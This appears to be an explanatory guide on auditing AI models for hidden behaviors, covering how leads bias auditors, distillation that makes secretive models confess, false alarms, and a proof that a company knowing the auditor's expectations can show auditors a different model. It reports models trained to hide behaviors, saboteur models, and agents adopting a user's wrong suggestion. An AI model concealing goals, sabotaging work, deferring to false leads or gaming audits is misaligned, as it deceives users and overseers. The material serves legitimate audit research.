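An auditor testing a chatbot can easily borrow the remedy used with simulated genes, which is to write down what each explanation predicts before running the test. If a full disk causes the deletions, they should stop when the disk is half empty and continue in tasks that don't involve databases. If database work is the cause, they should continue when the disk is half empty and stop in tasks that don't involve databases.

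An auditor should also vary the suspected cause in both directions. Agents that both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty component diagnosed it correctly in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% for those that changed it in only one direction. This may be partly because agents that already suspected the right component tested it more thoroughly.

### How an early idea takes over

A complaint often comes with a guess about the cause. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how such a guess affects AI agents. The agents answered questions about fictional people and events by searching a small set of documents, some supporting the right answer and some a wrong one. In one version, the user suggested the wrong answer, admitted being unsure and asked the agent to check.

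When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 42 and 43.5 percentage points for the two GPT-5.6 models. The suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The GPT models' searches turned up fewer documents that contradicted the user, perhaps because the models searched for the name the user had suggested. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened a contradicting document but still seemed to adopt the user's answer in 45% of those cases. A correct suggestion generally improved accuracy. An auditor who uses AI agents should therefore test how the chosen model handles a false lead before giving it a real one.

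Past work can also keep an agent on a failing approach. Xiao and Yu gave some agents a record of ten fruitless search steps and others an equally long neutral record. The fruitless record made eight of nine models less likely to change their approach, by 4 to 17 percentage points for seven of them and 63.5 for Qwen3-Next. Describing the work as someone else's made no detectable difference, so passing an audit to a new agent may not help if the old notes go with it.

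*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) adapts a classic psychology experiment to study how models test their own guesses. A model sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that obey a hidden rule. It then proposes other sets of three and learns whether they obey the rule. Suppose the rule is "increasing numbers" and the model guesses "even numbers that go up by two". The model can discover its mistake by trying 1, 5, 20, which obeys the rule but doesn't fit the guess. Trying 8, 10, 12 wouldn't help, because that set fits both.

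Models tended to propose sets that fit their guess. An auditor who tests only full disks makes the same mistake. Instructions to consider opposites or alternatives raised the success rate from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned before answering. These models are now old, and newer ones may need the advice less. Another remedy is to combine the findings of many parallel runs, as Anthropic did in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

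### Finding a secret in an ordinary model

An auditor who expects a hidden behavior may believe they have found one in a model that has none. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, came across this problem while testing a way to expose secretive models. They trained a student model on an AuditBench model's answers to ordinary questions, hoping the student would learn the hidden behavior faster than it learned to conceal it. The method worked for models that had learned their behavior from documents and had received the milder training against confessing. Under the most demanding instructions, these models confessed in 22% of their answers and their students in 65%.

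The researchers also wanted to know whether an auditor who had not been told the behavior could use these confessions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a random selection of a model's answers and asked it to describe the hidden behavior or conclude that there was none. As a control, they did the same with the original Llama model, which had no implanted behavior. The result depended on the standing instructions that Llama had received before it answered:

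| Llama's instructions | How often the auditor correctly found no hidden behavior |
|---|---|
| Only a name and a developer | 53% |
| It has a secret goal and should be open about it | 49% |
| It has a specific goal and must never deny it | 8% |

Under the last instructions, Llama usually made up a goal of keeping users engaged. The auditor knew that ordinary models make up goals under such instructions, but it was also told to commit to the most likely hidden behavior even if the evidence was weak, which probably added to the false alarms.

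Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a hidden behavior. With the name-only instructions, the auditor would raise about 42 false alarms among the 90 ordinary models. Even if it caught all 10 of the models with a hidden behavior, only 19% of its reports would be about one of them. With the instructions that forbid denial, the figure would be 11%.

A specific confession is better evidence than a vague one. The researchers also trained a student on an ordinary model's answers. For 12 of the 14 behaviors, at most 1.5% of this student's answers named the behavior. The exceptions were encouraging emotional attachment and promoting itself, at 16.5% each, because an invented goal of keeping users engaged or promoting the developer resembles these behaviors. An auditor should therefore ask an ordinary model the same questions and discount anything it also confesses to.

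The auditor identified the topic of a hidden behavior more reliably than its trigger. Under the most demanding instructions, it got at least the topic right 87% of the time with 20 answers from a student. Even with 50 answers, it described the behavior exactly only 49% of the time. For the model that withholds information to protect animals, it typically reported "advocacy for animal welfare" and missed the withholding. Students of the model that praises only Anthropic's researchers often said they favored all AI safety researchers. An auditor who took that literally might pose as a university researcher, see nothing unusual and wrongly clear the model.

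### When the developer knows what the auditor knows

In these experiments nobody was preparing for the auditor's questions. A company that knows what an auditor will check can arrange to pass. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove how far this can go for audits of fairness. They consider a system that makes yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, and use these definitions:

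- *h*ₚ is the model the company uses for its customers.
- *h*ₘ is the model whose answers the company shows the auditor. An honest company uses the same model for both.
- F is the set of fair models, which say yes equally often to two groups, such as men and women.
- Hₐ is the auditor's prior, the set of models that the auditor can reasonably expect to see, given what the auditor knows about the task.

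The auditor asks whether *h*ₘ is in F, which would make it look fair, and whether it is in Hₐ, which would make it look honest. The theorem states that a company that knows Hₐ can always pass both tests. The proof is short:

1. At least one model belongs to both F and Hₐ. Otherwise the auditor would know that the company was unfair without asking it anything.
2. The company knows what counts as fair and also knows Hₐ, so it can find such a model.
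3. It answers the auditor's questions with that model and keeps using *h*ₚ for its customers.

Suppose an auditor has 200 old loan applications, half from men and half from women, and knows that 55 of the men and 45 of the women repaid. The auditor will suspect manipulation if the bank's decisions differ from the repayment records in more than 15 cases. The bank's real model approves 60 men and 40 women and differs from the records in 14 cases, so its decisions look unfair but not manipulated.

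If the bank has the same records, it can approve everyone who repaid except five of the men, and add five women who didn't repay. It then approves 50 men and 50 women and disagrees with the records in only 10 cases, so it passes both tests.

If the bank doesn't have the records, it has to change its model's decisions without knowing which changes the auditor will notice. Suppose the 14 disagreements are split evenly between men and women. If the bank rejects ten approved men and approves ten rejected women, all chosen at random, its decisions will differ from the records in about 30 cases on average, and the auditor will probably catch it. A careful bank would change borderline decisions instead, because those changes would be harder to detect.

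Keeping the records private helps, but it isn't a complete defense. In experiments with census data and photographs of celebrities, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that companies could often hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. With up to 5,000 private examples, the auditor could eliminate this in one of four cases, where the task was to judge whether a person in a photograph was smiling. In the others, even unaltered models made so many mistakes that the auditor had to tolerate disagreements, and a dishonest company could hide its changes among them.

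The theorem assumes a deliberately chosen worst case for the auditor, in which the company recognizes every audit question, receives all of them before answering and knows the auditor's prior exactly. But Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that companies can often recognize auditors by their special research access, approved internet addresses or pattern of questions.

The proof doesn't cover language models, whose faults are harder to define than unequal approval rates. Still, a published lead gives a developer some of the same advantage. Once a newspaper has reported that an assistant favors Northmere when users mention retirement, the developer can correct the answers to only those questions. A hurried repair would have the same effect, even if the developer didn't intend to deceive anyone. An auditor should therefore test details the newspaper didn't print, through ordinary accounts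 and over several weeks.

### Following leads or searching freely

One reason to follow a lead is that it can supply a hypothesis, which is what auditors find hardest to come up with. The AuditBench agents often had the evidence but couldn't think of the right hypothesis. A lead also fixes the hypothesis before testing begins. This matters because an auditor who is willing to report any hidden behavior will find one in about half of ordinary models. Testing something specific, such as whether database work leads to deleted backups, can produce a clear no. And if a user has already lost files, more users will probably lose theirs while the auditor looks for something else.

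The case for open-ended search is that leads cover only what somebody noticed and chose to report. Before a model is released, there may be no users to complain. A developer can also prepare for a public lead more easily than for questions it can't predict. The best AuditBench tool broadened the search by having another model write 20 or 100 varied openings at once for the target to continue. This raised the success rate to 58.0%, though it hardly helped with the most secretive models.

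The best evidence for a broad search is the audit in which Treutlein and colleagues caught all three saboteurs. Petri ran with the same settings as in a routine pre-release check and produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. The human auditor, Sam Bowman, had two hours to study the results.

Bowman knew before he started that some of the models might be saboteurs. Petri's reports exposed only one of the three, because a few damning conversations barely changed averages over thousands. He found many of the damning conversations by reading the ones that Petri had scored as most bizarre. A broad search therefore needs time for reading as well as for running tests.

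### Dividing the budget

Leads and open-ended search find different faults, so an auditor should usually use both. The auditor can divide effort between them by regularly reassessing which is more likely to reveal a new fault.

Take the database lead again, with its 60% chance of being right and, if it is right, one deletion in 1,000 database tasks. Suppose the auditor also guesses that there is a 30% chance of some other serious fault, which would appear in 1 in 2,000 tasks from general use. The chances that the next task reveals a fault are

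database task: 0.6 × 1/1,000 = 6 in 10,000

general task: 0.3 × 1/2,000 = 1.5 in 10,000

The auditor should start with the lead. After about 2,100 clean database tasks, the chance that the lead is right has fallen to 15%. Database tasks and general tasks are then equally promising, and the auditor should run roughly two general tasks for every database task. As soon as one search finds its fault, the auditor should spend the rest of the budget on the other.

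| Budget | Database tasks if nothing turns up | General tasks if nothing turns up | Chance of finding the reported fault | Chance of finding the other fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 38% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 2,390 | 610 | 55% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 4,630 | 5,370 | 59% | 29% |

With 1,000 tasks, the auditor reaches the general search only if following the lead turns up something early. In the earlier calculation for this assistant, the auditor followed the lead for about 5,000 tasks because, by assumption, there was nothing else to find.

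The answer depends on guesses, so the auditor should try different ones. If the lead had only a 20% chance of being right, the auditor should begin the open-ended search after about 350 clean database tasks. An auditor who can't estimate these numbers could reserve a fifth of the budget for open-ended search if the budget is small, or half if it is large.

Whoever does the open-ended search should not know about the lead. Otherwise the lead may dominate both halves of the audit, as it did when agents read Petri's summaries. With AI agents, the auditor can simply leave the lead out of some agents' instructions. The auditor should also set aside some tests for a comparison model, such as the version from before the fault appeared, to see how many false alarms the method produces.

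### When to drop a lead

A long run of clean results is a good reason to drop a lead only if the tests could have shown the fault. A lead's topic is often more reliable than its exact trigger, so the auditor should test the topic more broadly before giving up. For example, if 29 database tasks with a nearly full disk show no deletions, the auditor should try other kinds of database work next. The full disk may have been a coincidence, and the fault may depend on the size of the database.

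Results that fit every explanation should not count for or against the lead. Gogleva and colleagues found that when two causes predicted nearly the same measurement, models correctly called the result uninformative only 30% to 53% of the time, and usually chose whichever prediction was slightly closer. If most of the support for a lead comes from such results, the auditor has learned very little since the first complaint.

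A lead is also suspect if the auditor has to keep revising it to fit the results. Suppose the assistant deletes nothing during database work, so the auditor decides that the complaint was about large files, and later that it was about old computers. Each of these is a new hypothesis, and the auditor shouldn't automatically give it the original 60%.

The auditor should also drop the lead if the main reason to continue is the time already spent. When that is hard to judge, a colleague or a new AI agent can look at the original complaint and the raw results without seeing the auditor's conclusions.

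The auditor should keep a record of a dropped lead and its clean tests, because new evidence can revive it. Suppose the chance that the database lead is right has fallen to 15%, and then another customer independently reports losing backups after database work. If such a report is ten times as likely when the lead is right as when it is wrong, the chance rises to 64%, and the auditor should test database tasks again.
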